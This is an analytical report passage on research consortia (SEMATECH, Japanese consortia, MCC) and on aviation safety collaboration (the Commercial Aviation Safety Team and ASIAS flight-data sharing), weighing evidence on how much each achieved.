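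They also found that the published tables had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. A more serious error was in the estimate of the cut in research spending that weighted every company equally. It was published as 1.04% of sales, but the correct figure was 0.01%, effectively zero. Irwin and Klenow's estimate of 1.53%, which gave larger companies more weight, was correct and by itself supports a figure of about $300 million.

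Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies, extended the data to 1998 and tried different groups of firms. The table gives some of their estimates of how membership changed research spending as a percentage of sales, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Companies and method | All companies equal | Larger companies count more |
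|---|---|---|
| 71 companies to 1993, as published | −1.04 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.45) |
| The same, corrected | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Chip manufacturers only, to 1993 | −0.68 (0.71) | −1.52 (0.54) |
| Chip manufacturers in the larger sample, to 1998 | −3.96 (5.04) | −2.25 (0.69) |
| The same, using year-to-year changes | −0.55 (9.43) | −0.71 (1.23) |

When larger companies are given more weight, every version shows members cutting their spending, and only the cut in the last version could easily be due to chance. When all companies count equally, none of the estimates is clearly different from zero. So the original result depends mostly on a few large companies, although Irwin and Klenow reported that it did not depend on Intel alone.

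The last row matters because the standard method is biased when a company's spending last year helps explain its spending this year and the data cover few years. Using year-to-year changes, with further statistical adjustments, avoids the bias but makes the estimates much less precise.

The table shows only immediate effects, but companies adjust their research budgets gradually. Flamm and Wang calculated that the immediate cut of 1.52% among chip manufacturers would grow to 2.3% in the long run. Other versions of the calculation gave much stranger results. For the broad-range manufacturers alone, with data to 1998, the long-run effect was a rise of 2.3% of sales if all companies counted equally and a fall of 8.7% of sales if larger ones counted more. That fall is hard to believe, because members were spending only about 11% of their sales on research.

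SEMATECH's effect may also have varied over time. When larger companies are given more weight, the estimated cut in member chipmakers' research spending was about 2% of sales from 1988 to 1997 and 5.5% in 1998. Other chipmakers sharply increased their research in 1998, and Flamm and Wang speculate that members did not need to because their joint work had already put them ahead. They also found a small rise in research spending among equipment makers that cooperated with SEMATECH, but could not rule out that the true effect was zero.

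The researchers concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but they had serious reservations even about that because the model did not fit the data well.

### Was the cut a success?

Irwin and Klenow interpreted the cut to mean that members were getting the same knowledge for less money. *No Thanks For Sharing*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cited the same estimate as evidence that SEMATECH had not generated the research it was meant to.

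Part of the saving may have been public money replacing private money. But the government paid only about $100 million a year, which would explain at most a third of the $300 million if each public dollar replaced one private dollar. Less duplication could explain the rest, as could an agreement among members to compete less hard in research, a possibility Flamm and Wang raised.

Spending figures can't show whether members had only stopped repeating each other's experiments or were competing less hard. Productivity figures might have shown this, because members would know as much as before in the first case and probably less in the second, but those figures were too noisy.

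The test can fail in the other direction too, because sharing research can make companies spend more. Flamm and Wang describe two companies that must each complete the same preliminary projects before starting a project of their own. Suppose the preliminary work costs $60 million, each company's own project costs $50 million, and each would earn $100 million. Alone, each would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each pays $80 million to earn $100 million. Total research spending rises from zero to $160 million, even though the companies joined only to avoid paying for the same work twice. Irwin and Klenow predict that spending will fall, on the assumption that joint research replaces research the members would have done anyway.

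Flamm and Wang add that savings on research make the industry more profitable, which attracts new companies that do their own research. They also argue that a government can have a reason to subsidise a consortium even if its members only want to share research. As Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962, an inventor who can't charge each customer the full value of an invention may do too little research, even if no rival learns from that research. But companies racing to patent the same invention can do too much.

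### What members got for their dues

Another approach is to ask members what the research was worth to them. According to Irwin and Klenow, Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, in return for about $17 million a year. SEMATECH later made a much bigger claim, with one of its strategists putting members' return on their investment at 540% a year, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*. Both figures come from organisations with a reason to defend their spending.

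Link, Teece and Finan (1996) made a more careful attempt in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*. They took a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993, surveyed member companies on the value of the results, and calculated a rate of return. As Flamm and Wang point out, the companies had never consistently tracked these benefits, so the answers are somewhat suspect. Link and his co-authors counted a company's benefit as zero if it would not name a figure, which they thought probably made their estimates too low.

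Even an accurate figure for members would be little help in judging whether taxpayers got good value. Suppose a project costs $120 million, the government pays half, and the members gain $100 million. The members earn a 67% return on their $60 million, although the project cost $20 million more than it was worth to them. It could still be a good use of public money if other chipmakers get better machines or customers get cheaper chips. But some of the members' gains may be sales they took from competitors, which don't benefit the country. Link, Teece and Finan did not try to estimate a return to the public.

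In a 1996 doctoral dissertation that Flamm and Wang summarise, John Horrigan tried to measure the benefits of SEMATECH by looking at how share prices moved when it announced technical results. Members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained strongly, while specialist chipmakers such as Intel and Texas Instruments gained little. He also found some evidence that companies outside SEMATECH benefited.

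If Horrigan is right, Irwin and Klenow's sample excluded the members that gained the most. One would also expect his result if competition among chipmakers passed much of the benefit to their customers.

The only evidence Flamm and Wang considered certain was that many members kept paying for SEMATECH after federal funding stopped. This shows that those members valued the consortium, but not what it was worth to anyone else.

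### Japanese consortia

Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) studied a much larger sample in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, which covers company consortia sponsored by the Japanese government between 1980 and 1992. They compiled a nearly complete list from government records and had usable company data on about 145 of the consortia.

Branstetter and Sakakibara measured the consortia's success by patents. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office identified the patent classes that matched each consortium's goals. The researchers then counted patents in those classes before, during and after the joint work, for nearly 500 companies, including some that had not taken part. They also counted the companies' American patents, which tended to cover only their most promising ideas because a Japanese firm had to translate and rewrite each application for the American system.

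Companies inside and outside the consortia patented more in the chosen fields after the joint work began. Outsiders may have patented more because the government picked fields that were about to grow anyway, or because they learned from the consortia's results. The increase was larger for participants, which took out roughly 40% to 75% more patents than comparable outsiders in each of the first six years, after adjusting for their earlier record and research spending.

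Most of that gap probably arose because consortia tended to include companies that were already strong in research, not because of the joint research itself. The gap was already more than 60% in the year a consortium started, when the participants can hardly have had many joint results to patent. When Branstetter and Sakakibara made a stricter comparison, of each company with its own record in the same field, the benefit of taking part fell to about 5%, measured in American patents, though it was still statistically significant.

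The participants' lead also shrank about six to eight years after the start and then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that patent ownership was the reason. Before 1990, many patents from joint research belonged to the consortium rather than to the company whose engineers had made the discovery. A company could therefore do better by holding back a good idea until the project ended and then patenting it alone. Companies may also have needed time to build on what they had learned.

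Not all consortia did equally well. Branstetter and Sakakibara examined several features that might explain the differences:

- **Spillovers.** They assumed that companies working on similar technologies have more to learn from each other, and measured similarity by comparing the companies' patents on a scale from 0 to 1. Companies did better in consortia where the other members' technology was closer to their own. In the strictest test, an increase of 0.2 on this scale went with about a quarter more American patents.
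- **Basic research.** They used a survey of Japanese research managers to rate how basic or applied each consortium's work was. The more basic it was, the better the results. This came from a smaller group of consortia, and they could not test it as strictly.
- **Competition between members.** They used market data on 591 products to see how often members sold the same things. Consortia of direct rivals generally did worse, but the effect was not statistically significant in the strictest test and changed direction in the smaller group.

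In theory, consortia of direct rivals should do worse. If joint research lowers every member's costs, competition forces prices down and customers get most of the benefit, so members have less reason to put effort into the research. The Japanese data support this only weakly. The evidence for choosing members with similar technology is much stronger. Companies with similar technology often make similar products, though, so it can be hard to choose them and also avoid direct rivals.

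Basic research may avoid the conflict, because it is far enough from any product that even direct rivals have less to lose by sharing it. SEMATECH took a different approach and worked on machines that all its members bought and none sold. Its members were direct rivals and most of its projects were short-term, so it does not resemble the most successful Japanese consortia on two of these three features.

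Neither a central laboratory nor, more surprisingly, the size of a consortium's budget made a clear difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that a consortium's design may matter more than its funding. But they often had to assume that a consortium's money was split equally among companies and across years, and errors in the spending data could have hidden a real effect of budget size.

In *Japanese Research Consortia*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997) found that companies that often took part in consortia spent more on research as a result and got more out of it, partly because of greater spillovers between members. This contrasts with SEMATECH and shows that lower research spending is not a general result of joining a consortium.

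### Two disappointments

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was also based in Austin. American companies set it up in 1982, five years before SEMATECH, largely in response to a Japanese government project on artificial intelligence. According to a National Academies report, it worked on artificial intelligence, computer design, manufacturing and superconductivity, and almost all its funding was private. It was meant to do long-term research, but its members wanted commercial returns sooner. It later added work on networks and telecommunications. According to the trade magazine PCD&F, it closed in 2001.

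The Japanese evidence suggests that MCC's long-term research should have been an advantage. But the Japanese government helped pay for its consortia, while MCC depended on dues from companies that had to justify the expense. SEMATECH avoided much of the conflict between long-term research and this pressure by choosing projects that would produce results within a few years.

In 1989 seven American computer and chip companies announced U.S. Memories, a plan to manufacture memory chips together so that computer makers would depend less on Japanese suppliers. Memory chips then became cheaper and easier to buy, and most of the computer makers whose money the venture needed decided not to invest. It collapsed in early 1990 without building a factory. U.S. Memories was a plan for joint production, not research, but it had a similar weakness, since companies that had supported it during a shortage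 lost interest when the shortage ended.

People arguing for new consortia rarely mention failures like these, and few consortia of any kind are carefully evaluated. Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D* counts hundreds of research agreements between American companies in the 1990s. Link and Finan (1997), in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, found very few detailed studies of what members had gained from such ventures. Managers and member companies did not evaluate them because they believed an evaluation would lack rigour.

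SEMATECH drew more attention than most consortia because it was large and publicly funded, and because the industry it was meant to save recovered. People who judge consortia by the famous ones will expect too much of the next one. Branstetter and Sakakibara's list is a better guide because it also includes obscure projects, and they found an average gain of about 5%. Even that may overstate the likely gain from a proposed consortium, since their list leaves out any that, like U.S. Memories, collapsed before they started work.

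## The Commercial Aviation Safety Team from 1997: agreeing on which dangers to remove first

In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people. In July a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island, killing 230. The crashes came towards the end of an unusually bad period for American airlines, which had 13 major fatal accidents in the 30 months to January 1997. Those accidents killed 841 people, according to AeroSafety World (2007), the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation.

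President Clinton appointed the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, led by Vice President Al Gore. Its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) called commercial aviation the safest way to travel, with 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures. But that rate had hardly moved in two decades, and traffic was growing. Boeing projected that if the world's accident rate did not fall, an airliner would crash somewhere almost every week by 2015. The commission asked government and industry to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years.

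There were already plenty of ideas for doing this. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000) mentions more than a thousand safety recommendations from the 1990s alone, and a single conference in January 1995 produced 173 that it considered high priority. But AviationPros' *U.S. on Pace to Cut Accidents by 80%* reported nine years later that there had been little agreement on which should come first or who should pay. Officials also told GAO that earlier efforts had generally failed when one group went ahead without the others whose help it needed.

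### Who sat at the table

Airlines, manufacturers and the government each control part of what makes a flight safe. Manufacturers design the aircraft, airlines train the crews and maintain the fleet, and the government runs air traffic control and writes the rules. US Airways found that many of its planes were approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, too fast and too steeply. The airline could not solve this alone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had to change the approach procedure, and the airport installed equipment to guide planes down at the right angle.

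In January 1997, a month before Gore's commission reported, the airlines' trade association, Boeing and the largest pilots' union founded a joint safety team without the government. Bozin, the trade association's senior director for safety, writes in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* that they spent the first year studying fatal accidents and drawing up a safety agenda. The FAA announced its own agenda in April 1998, and it closely matched theirs because the two sides had already been meeting to merge their work. They formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in mid-1998, although most accounts date it to 1997.

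Its members included:

- the trade associations of the large and regional airlines
- Boeing, Airbus and the engine makers
- two pilots' unions
- the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation
- the FAA, NASA, the Defense Department and Europe's aviation regulators

The air traffic controllers' union first took part as an observer and later became a member.

The Team had two chairpersons, one from industry and one from government. Each organisation sent senior officials who could commit it to specific actions, so decisions did not have to go back to every company for approval. The Team worked by consensus, and members expected one another to support its decisions. They could speak freely because the discussions were confidential and nobody could pass on another member's sensitive data without permission.

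### From accident reports to a short list

The Team started with a list of the fatal accidents and destroyed aircraft in American airline operations from 1987 to 1996, and sorted them by type. Three types caused the most deaths. One was controlled flight into terrain, in which the crew of a working aircraft fly it into the ground or water, usually in darkness or cloud. The others were loss of control in flight and accidents during approach and landing.

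American accidents were so few that data on them alone could be misleading, so Bozin compared them with accidents worldwide from the same ten years. Controlled flight into terrain killed the most people worldwide, while loss of control was the biggest problem in the United States. All four fatal runway collisions between aircraft involved American operators at American airports. Bozin thought accidents abroad could also show what happens without some of the safeguards American airlines relied on, such as complete radar coverage.

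For each danger, the Team set up two groups in succession, each with members from industry and government. The first, an analysis team, studied past accidents to work out what could have prevented them. The analysis team for controlled flight into terrain studied ten well-documented accidents from several countries. It wrote out the sequence of events in each, including what the pilots and controllers did and what equipment failed. It then listed everything that had gone wrong, including problems the official investigators had not explicitly noted, and proposed measures against each. It ended up with 106 possible measures, each scored for how well it would prevent such accidents, and checked its findings against earlier studies.

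An implementation team then asked whether each measure was practical. It considered the technology, the cost, the time needed, and whether the measure would fit into daily operations, require a lengthy change in regulation, and be acceptable to the public. It combined or dropped measures until it had a manageable number. The remaining measures became safety enhancements, the Team's term for specific measures its members agree to put in place. Each came with a plan setting out who would do what, by when and at what estimated cost.

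The other analysis teams listed 192 possible measures for approach and landing, 292 for loss of control, 30 for turbulence and 22 for runway collisions. By October 2007 the Team had turned all this work into 65 safety projects and completed 40 of them.

Splitting the work between two groups was probably important. In the airline programme, the analysis teams came to rank measures only by how many accidents they would prevent, and left cost to the second group. A parallel programme for private flying considered cost from the start. GAO reports that cost, acceptability to pilots and a wish to avoid new regulations strongly influenced its choices, and that it settled on training and other measures that private pilots could more easily afford. The two programmes aren't fully comparable, because private pilots have less money than airlines. Even so, people who judge how well a measure works may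 be tempted to score an expensive one too low if they will also have to pay for it. An airline representative could still oppose a costly measure in the second group, but only after an analysis team had scored its safety benefit.

The Team began with problems that others had already studied, rather than taking the dangers strictly in order of size. Starting with these helped members get used to the method and to each other. As a result, the Team did not start work on loss of control, the largest cause of fatal accidents among American airlines, until September 1999, which was 17 months after the FAA had announced the programme.

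### Scoring a safety enhancement

As the implementation teams finished their plans, the resulting projects would compete for the same money. The Team therefore created a permanent group of analysts to compare them. They weighted each past accident by its severity and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. They then tracked how far members had put the project into practice. In simplified form, the calculation is

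risk removed = share of fatality risk × effectiveness × share of fleet covered

As an invented example, suppose that flying into terrain accounts for 25% of the risk of dying on an airline flight, a warning device would prevent 60% of such accidents, and 80% of the fleet has it. The device then removes 25% × 60% × 80% = 12% of the total risk.

The last factor explains why good ideas can take years to have much effect. If only 20% of the fleet had the device, it would remove 3% of the risk. Bozin pointed out that airlines would still be flying many of their existing aircraft in 2007, so new technology would make little difference by then unless it could be fitted to those planes. Terrain warning systems could be, and by the end of 1999 airlines had fitted them to about 4,000 aircraft already in service. About a year later, FlightGlobal reported that more than 6,000 American-registered aircraft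 had the equipment.

The effects of two measures against the same danger can overlap, so they can't simply be added. Suppose, in the same example, that better pilot training would prevent half of all accidents of this kind. On its own, it would remove 12.5% of total risk. But the device has already removed 12 of the 25 percentage points, so the training removes half of the remaining 13, or 6.5. Together they remove 18.5%, not 24.5%. Separate teams that each scored their own proposals could easily count the same prevented accident twice.

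The formula also shows how ambitious the 80% goal was. According to GAO, the six dangers that the airline programme had chosen caused 79% of fatal commercial accidents between 1988 and 1997, so even perfect measures against them on every aircraft would have prevented at most 79% of those accidents. The FAA had separate programmes for some other causes, such as sabotage and exploding fuel tanks.

The analysts also compared costs with benefits, and the Team left out expensive measures that would have added little safety. It estimated that accidents cost American airlines an average of $90 per flight, or about $1.05 billion a year, and that the approved projects would reduce this to $32 per flight. The projects would cost industry and government $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year. These savings depend on the experts' estimates of effectiveness, so if those estimates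 were too optimistic, both the safety gain and the financial return would be overstated.

Those scores were hard to check against what happened later, because fatal airline accidents are too rare to show whether any single measure works. GAO therefore wanted the teams to measure more common events that tend to precede accidents. Its review covered the FAA's whole programme, including private flying and cabin safety, and found that by 2000 only one of the five teams that had begun carrying out measures had a way of doing this. GAO also found that the airline programme's tracking system was not detailed enough to show whether members were doing what they had agreed, and that the FAA had a history of not following through on important safety recommendations.

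### What the 83% measures

The Team is best known for an 83% fall in the risk of dying on an American commercial flight. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) dates the fall to 1998 to 2008 and attributes it to the Team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The Team's supporters often leave out these other causes. *CAST Safety Enhancements*, an entry on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, says the Team achieved the 83% reduction by carrying out its most promising safety enhancements, and dates the result to 2007.

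The figures reported in 2007 were lower. AeroSafety World reported that the Team's own analysts estimated the risk had fallen by 73%. Robert Matthews, who wrote the article, was an FAA safety analyst who had taken part in the Team's work for more than ten years, so he had no obvious reason to understate its success. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported that the fatal accident rate had fallen by about 65% when the ten-year period ended that September.

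| Fall | What fell | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | Fatality risk on US commercial flights | 1998 to 2008 | FAA |
| 73% | Fatality risk, from estimates of what each project prevents | Up to late 2007 | AeroSafety World |
| About 65% | Fatal accidents per departure | Ten years to September 2007 | Arkansas Democrat-Gazette |

The 73% comes from the scoring method described above, so it is largely a calculation of what the safety enhancements should have prevented. The 65% comes from counting accidents, but it counts a crash that kills everyone aboard the same as an accident that kills one person. The only fatal accident on an American airliner in the first nine months of 2007 was the death of a mechanic who fell while closing the door of a parked plane. A measure of fatality risk gives such an accident very little weight, which may partly explain why the 83% is higher. The 65%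 is also uncertain, because the newspaper separately reports that the rate fell from one fatal accident in nearly 2 million departures to one in about 4.5 million, a drop of only about 56%.

The official rate was a three-year average because crashes are so sporadic, but even three years contain very few of them. *Safer Skies* (2003), an article by the Air Line Pilots Association, lists 16 fatal accidents in fiscal years 1994 to 1996, the baseline for the 80% goal. If traffic had stayed the same, going from three accidents to four in a later three-year period would have changed an 81% drop into a 75% drop. A single fatal accident, such as a mechanic's fall, could therefore decide whether the industry met its goal.

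Luck can easily make a difference of this size. If flying had become 65% safer, one would expect 5.6 fatal accidents in three years instead of 16. Assuming accidents happen independently, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of three or fewer, which would look like a fall of at least 81%. The goal also dated from an unusually bad run of accidents, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat afterwards even if nobody had done anything.

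The Team's own measure has a similar problem. The Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto*, a chart of American airline accidents, measures risk in "full planeload equivalents". An accident that kills half the people aboard presumably counts as half a planeload. The 65 accidents in those 23 years add up to 13.9 planeloads, or about 0.6 a year, so a single crash with no survivors adds as much to the total as 20 average months.

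### The worldwide trend

Flying was also getting safer in the rest of the world. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra, a former graduate student there, found that passenger deaths per boarding on commercial flights have fallen by about 7% a year since the late 1960s, according to MIT News' *Study*.

| Period | Worldwide risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
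| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

A fall of 7% a year reduces the risk by about 52% in a decade, since 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.48. If American flying would have followed this trend anyway, the Team and everything else peculiar to the United States would account for at most the other 31 percentage points of the 83% fall. That would still be a big improvement, because it would remove almost two-thirds of the risk that the trend would have left.

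However, the two figures measure different things. Barnett and Torra's figure includes deliberate attacks, such as the hijackings of September 2001, while the Team's excludes all security-related events. Barnett and Torra also average over whole decades for the entire world, so their figure improves when any country's airlines become safer. The Team's figure compares two points in time in one country that was already among the safest.

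It is also unclear whether American flying would have followed the world trend. According to Gore's commission, the American accident rate had been flat for two decades before 1997, while the worldwide risk of death roughly halved every ten years. If the American rate had stayed flat, the Team and other changes of the period would deserve credit for more than 31 points. The Team also had some influence on the world trend after 1997. By 2007 China had committed to 27 of the safety enhancements, and more than 12,000 pilots in Latin America and elsewhere in the Americas had taken training based on the Team's work.

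The FAA says that deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95% in the 20 years to 2018. A fall of 7% a year, the world average, would have come to about 77%, so American flying seems to have improved faster. The Team probably contributed, since it worked on the accidents that were killing the most people and those accidents became rare. But the airlines were also buying better aircraft with more reliable engines over the same years, and nobody has separated the effects. Economists could compare SEMATECH's members with other chipmakers, but the Team's measures were meant for every American airline, so there is no similar group of outsiders.

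### Why the airlines took part

Airlines had good reason to worry about each other's accidents. GAO projected that, if the accident rate did not change, growing traffic would raise the number of fatal commercial accidents from about six a year to nine by 2007. Passengers hear about crashes rather than accident rates, and *Improving Air Safety*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, warned that the public might find the growing number of accidents unacceptable even though each flight was as safe as before. That reaction would have hurt even an airline with a perfect record.

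An airline also had little to gain from keeping a safety improvement to itself. Accidents are too rare for passengers to easily tell which airline is safer. At one fatal accident in 2 million flights, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would average one every four years. An airline twice as dangerous would still have a better than one-in-three chance of going two years without one. And an airline that advertised its safety would remind customers that planes crash, then look foolish after its next accident. Robert Crandall, the chairman of American Airlines, told Gore's commission, "We would like the public to take safety and security as a given," which would leave airlines to compete on fares and schedules.

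The FAA could also force airlines to act. The commission wanted government and industry to work as partners, but said that where companies were unwilling, government "must use its full authority to enforce the law". A company that volunteered could influence the details and might get the work done sooner. Boeing had just agreed to modify the rudders on hundreds of its 737s, and the commission expected it to complete many of the changes before the government could finish writing a rule.

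The Team was less voluntary in practice than its own description suggests. The first two dangers the airline programme acted on were engine failures and flight into terrain. The FAA issued binding orders for more detailed engine inspections, which covered more than 90% of the jet engines on American airlines. Airlines began installing terrain warning systems early, but the FAA made them compulsory in March 2000. These rules also prevented free-riding, because an airline that contributed nothing to the Team's work still had to pay for its own inspections and equipment.

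The FAA used milder pressure for measures that never became law. By 2018 its inspectors were checking whether each airline had considered the risks the Team had identified, and an airline that hadn't could expect closer surveillance. Airlines were still free to choose a different remedy from the Team's.

### The goal for 2025

After 2008 the Team set a new goal of halving the fatality risk on American commercial flights between 2010 and 2025. With most of the main causes of fatal accidents under control, it relied less on past accidents and more on data from ordinary flights, which airlines had begun to pool in 2007.

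ALPA's *How the U.S. airline industry drastically improved air travel safety* reported 12 years without a fatal crash on an American commercial airline. The union gave the Team some of the credit, but it considered the stricter rules on pilots' training and experience enacted in 2010 one of the most important improvements. Before then, a co-pilot on most passenger flights needed only a licence that took as little as 190 hours of flying to earn.

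On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026) reports that a National Academies committee later found that the FAA and the Army had not done enough to identify and address recurring collision risks there.

Whether the 2025 goal was met may depend on how many years are averaged. If the airliner counts as one full planeload, 2025 alone was about 65% worse than the average year between 2000 and 2022. Averaged over 2023 to 2025, the same crash comes to a third of a planeload a year, about 45% better than the 2000 to 2022 average, ignoring other accidents and the growth in traffic. These percentages don't settle whether the goal was met, because its baseline is 2010, but they show that one crash can be enough to miss it.

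The Team has since become part of the U.S. Aviation Safety Team. According to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, this larger body also includes the corresponding groups for helicopters, drones and private flying.

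## Pooling flight data, 2007–2026: protection for those who report, and what was missed

In August 2006 a Comair regional jet tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed. It was the first fatal accident of its kind in 20 years. FAA analysts then searched 5.4 million safety records and found 116 earlier cases of crews departing from the wrong runway. Jay Pardee, whose office did the search, said in Flight Safety Foundation's *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)* (2008) that probably no single airline would have found more than one in its own records.

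An airline with one odd event in its files can't tell whether it was a fluke or part of a pattern. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team had learned mostly from crashes, which were becoming rarer. In October 2007 the FAA and the airlines set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) to combine what they knew about ordinary flights and small mistakes.

### Where the data come from

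Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and other aviation workers can report mistakes and dangers. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes names from the reports before passing them on.

Many airlines also have their own programmes, in which employees report errors to the company. A committee that includes an FAA inspector typically reviews the reports each month. The FAA gives an example from 2017, when a crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower and reported it themselves. They said they had seen only the taxiway lights, and a flooded electrical box was found to have put out the runway lights. A crew afraid of losing their licences might have kept quiet, and the next crew could have made the same mistake.

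Aircraft record their speed, height, flap position and much else on routine flights, whether or not anyone is willing to report a problem. The airline's software then picks out flights that went outside normal limits, for example by approaching the runway too fast. Twenty American airlines routinely analysed such recordings in 2008, and 61 had voluntary reporting programmes.

Recordings are good for counting how often something happens, while reports help to explain why it happens. A recording can show that a plane descended steeply, but not that the crew had misunderstood an instruction. Reports are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because they cover only events that someone noticed and chose to write up.

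### What an airline hands over

The FAA chose the MITRE Corporation to run the system. MITRE is a non-profit that operates research centres for the federal government, and it doesn't compete with the airlines or regulate them. According to NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, this reassures operators that worry about privacy. MITRE is neutral between airlines, but it isn't independent of the government, because the FAA pays for the programme.

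Each airline signs an agreement with MITRE on how to remove identities from its data, combine the data with other airlines' and use the result. In the original design, the recordings and reports stayed on the airline's premises. The airline removed the names of the company and crew, and software sent MITRE only summary figures, encrypted and in one direction. MITRE might learn what share of approaches to an airport were too fast, for instance, without receiving a list of flights. Summaries matter because removing names does not always hide the airline. If only one airline flies a certain aircraft to a small airport, anyone can guess whose record it is.

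Analysts also wanted to know the conditions surrounding an event. NASA developed a way to attach airport weather to a flight without showing analysts the flight number, airline or pilots. In 2015, after eight years of working together, the participants agreed to let analysts combine different records of the same flight.

Access to the pool is restricted. An executive board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions approves the studies, and participants' experts join the study teams. Participants can also get permission to run queries, depending on the kind of data they supply.

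Since 2010 airlines have also been able to compare their own figures with a combined figure for similar airlines. If 3% of an airline's approaches to an airport are too fast and the average is 1%, the airline learns that it has a problem, but not which competitor does best. SEMATECH's blind benchmarking served much the same purpose. The comparison also gives airlines a reason to contribute, because ASIAS can reserve it for those that take part, which it cannot do with a safety warning.

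Seven airlines joined ASIAS in 2007, according to its published history, and more than 220 operators of all kinds have now joined. But membership can overstate how much data the pool holds. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reported that members accounted for 95% of American airline operations, while the pool had recordings for only about 41%. Some members had no recording programme, and some aircraft were too old for one. One airline captured only 60% to 75% of its data each month because it lacked the maintenance staff to download the rest.

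### What the law promises

Aircraft record pilots' mistakes whether or not the pilots report them. Without limits on how the recordings were used, an airline could search them for reasons to discipline a pilot, and the FAA could search them for violations. Pilots' unions therefore wanted legal protection first. The FAA, the airlines and the unions spent about ten years on discussions and rule-making before the FAA issued its guidance on recording programmes in 2004.

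Section 13.401 of the federal aviation regulations now bars the FAA from using data from an approved recording programme in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Section 91.25 gives similar protection to reports sent to NASA, except for information about accidents and crimes. The airlines' own reporting programmes protect pilots who report mistakes such as misreading an altitude, but exclude crimes, drug and alcohol use, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety.

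The other promise is that reports will be kept secret. Journalists and lawyers could otherwise use freedom of information law to request reports in the FAA's files. A 1996 law requires the FAA to withhold safety information that companies supply voluntarily if the agency finds that releasing it would discourage them from supplying more and that withholding it is consistent with safety. A 2012 law specifically exempts data collected through the reporting and recording programmes from disclosure. These laws restrict what the FAA can release, but a court could still order an airline to produce its own reports in a lawsuit.

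Confidentiality also keeps most of the data from the FAA inspectors who oversee individual airlines. In 2013 only about 70 FAA accounts had access to confidential data, and most belonged to people who worked on ASIAS or with the Team. Of the inspectors and analysts who told auditors they knew of the system, 74% thought national trends would improve their oversight. The FAA had planned to provide these trends by 2010, then postponed the date to 2015. HSToday reported that a 2021 audit found inspectors still had no access to them. Confidentiality is a weak excuse for the delay, because the FAA can tell inspectors about a nationwide problem with an aircraft type without exposing any pilot or airline.

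### False alarms near mountains

The first ASIAS study examined the terrain warning systems that the Team had promoted. Flight recordings showed clusters of alarms near several airports in mountainous areas, and many of these alarms seemed false. Pilots who hear too many false alarms may hesitate when an alarm is real.

The board approved the study in December 2007. Analysts plotted where the alarms had gone off and compared those locations with terrain height, the radar tracks of arriving planes and the minimum altitudes controllers could assign them. At one airport, at least six planes had dropped below one of these minimums in a single day. Controllers had also told some crews to turn sharply or descend quickly. The warning computer reacts to how fast a plane is closing on the ground, so it can sound the alarm even if the crew is about to level off.

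An airline would have struggled to work this out alone. It knew where its own planes had set off alarms but needed the FAA's radar tracks and altitude limits to see why. Different organisations also controlled the possible remedies, which included better warning software, new minimum altitudes and changes to the arrival routes.

In 2009 the Team adopted its first safety enhancements based on this work, three according to ASIAS and two according to the FAA. The FAA says reports of nuisance alarms then fell, but gives no figures. A fall in reports could also mean that crews had stopped reporting the alarms.

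The pool became more important to the Team over time. By late 2013 only five of the Team's 76 safety enhancements had come from confidential ASIAS data, but by August 2018 all of the latest 22 were based on ASIAS data.

Pooled data can also show that a remedy hasn't worked. At Denver, planes landing on two parallel runways kept setting off collision alarms. In June 2019 controllers began keeping planes bound for different runways 1,000 feet apart in height as they turned towards the airport. An FAA (2022) alert reported that this had reduced alarms during the turn, but that alarms on final approach had increased, leaving the overall rate about the same. ASIAS analysts then supported a team from the FAA and industry, whose work led to a new approach to one of the runways at an angle of three degrees. The FAA introduced it on 30 November 2023, according to the flight-tracking company Aireon.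 The effort took about a decade.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a sensor falsely indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response.

In August 2018, less than three months before the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA said that the operators supplying data to ASIAS accounted for 99% of American commercial airline operations. Some of those airlines were already flying the MAX.

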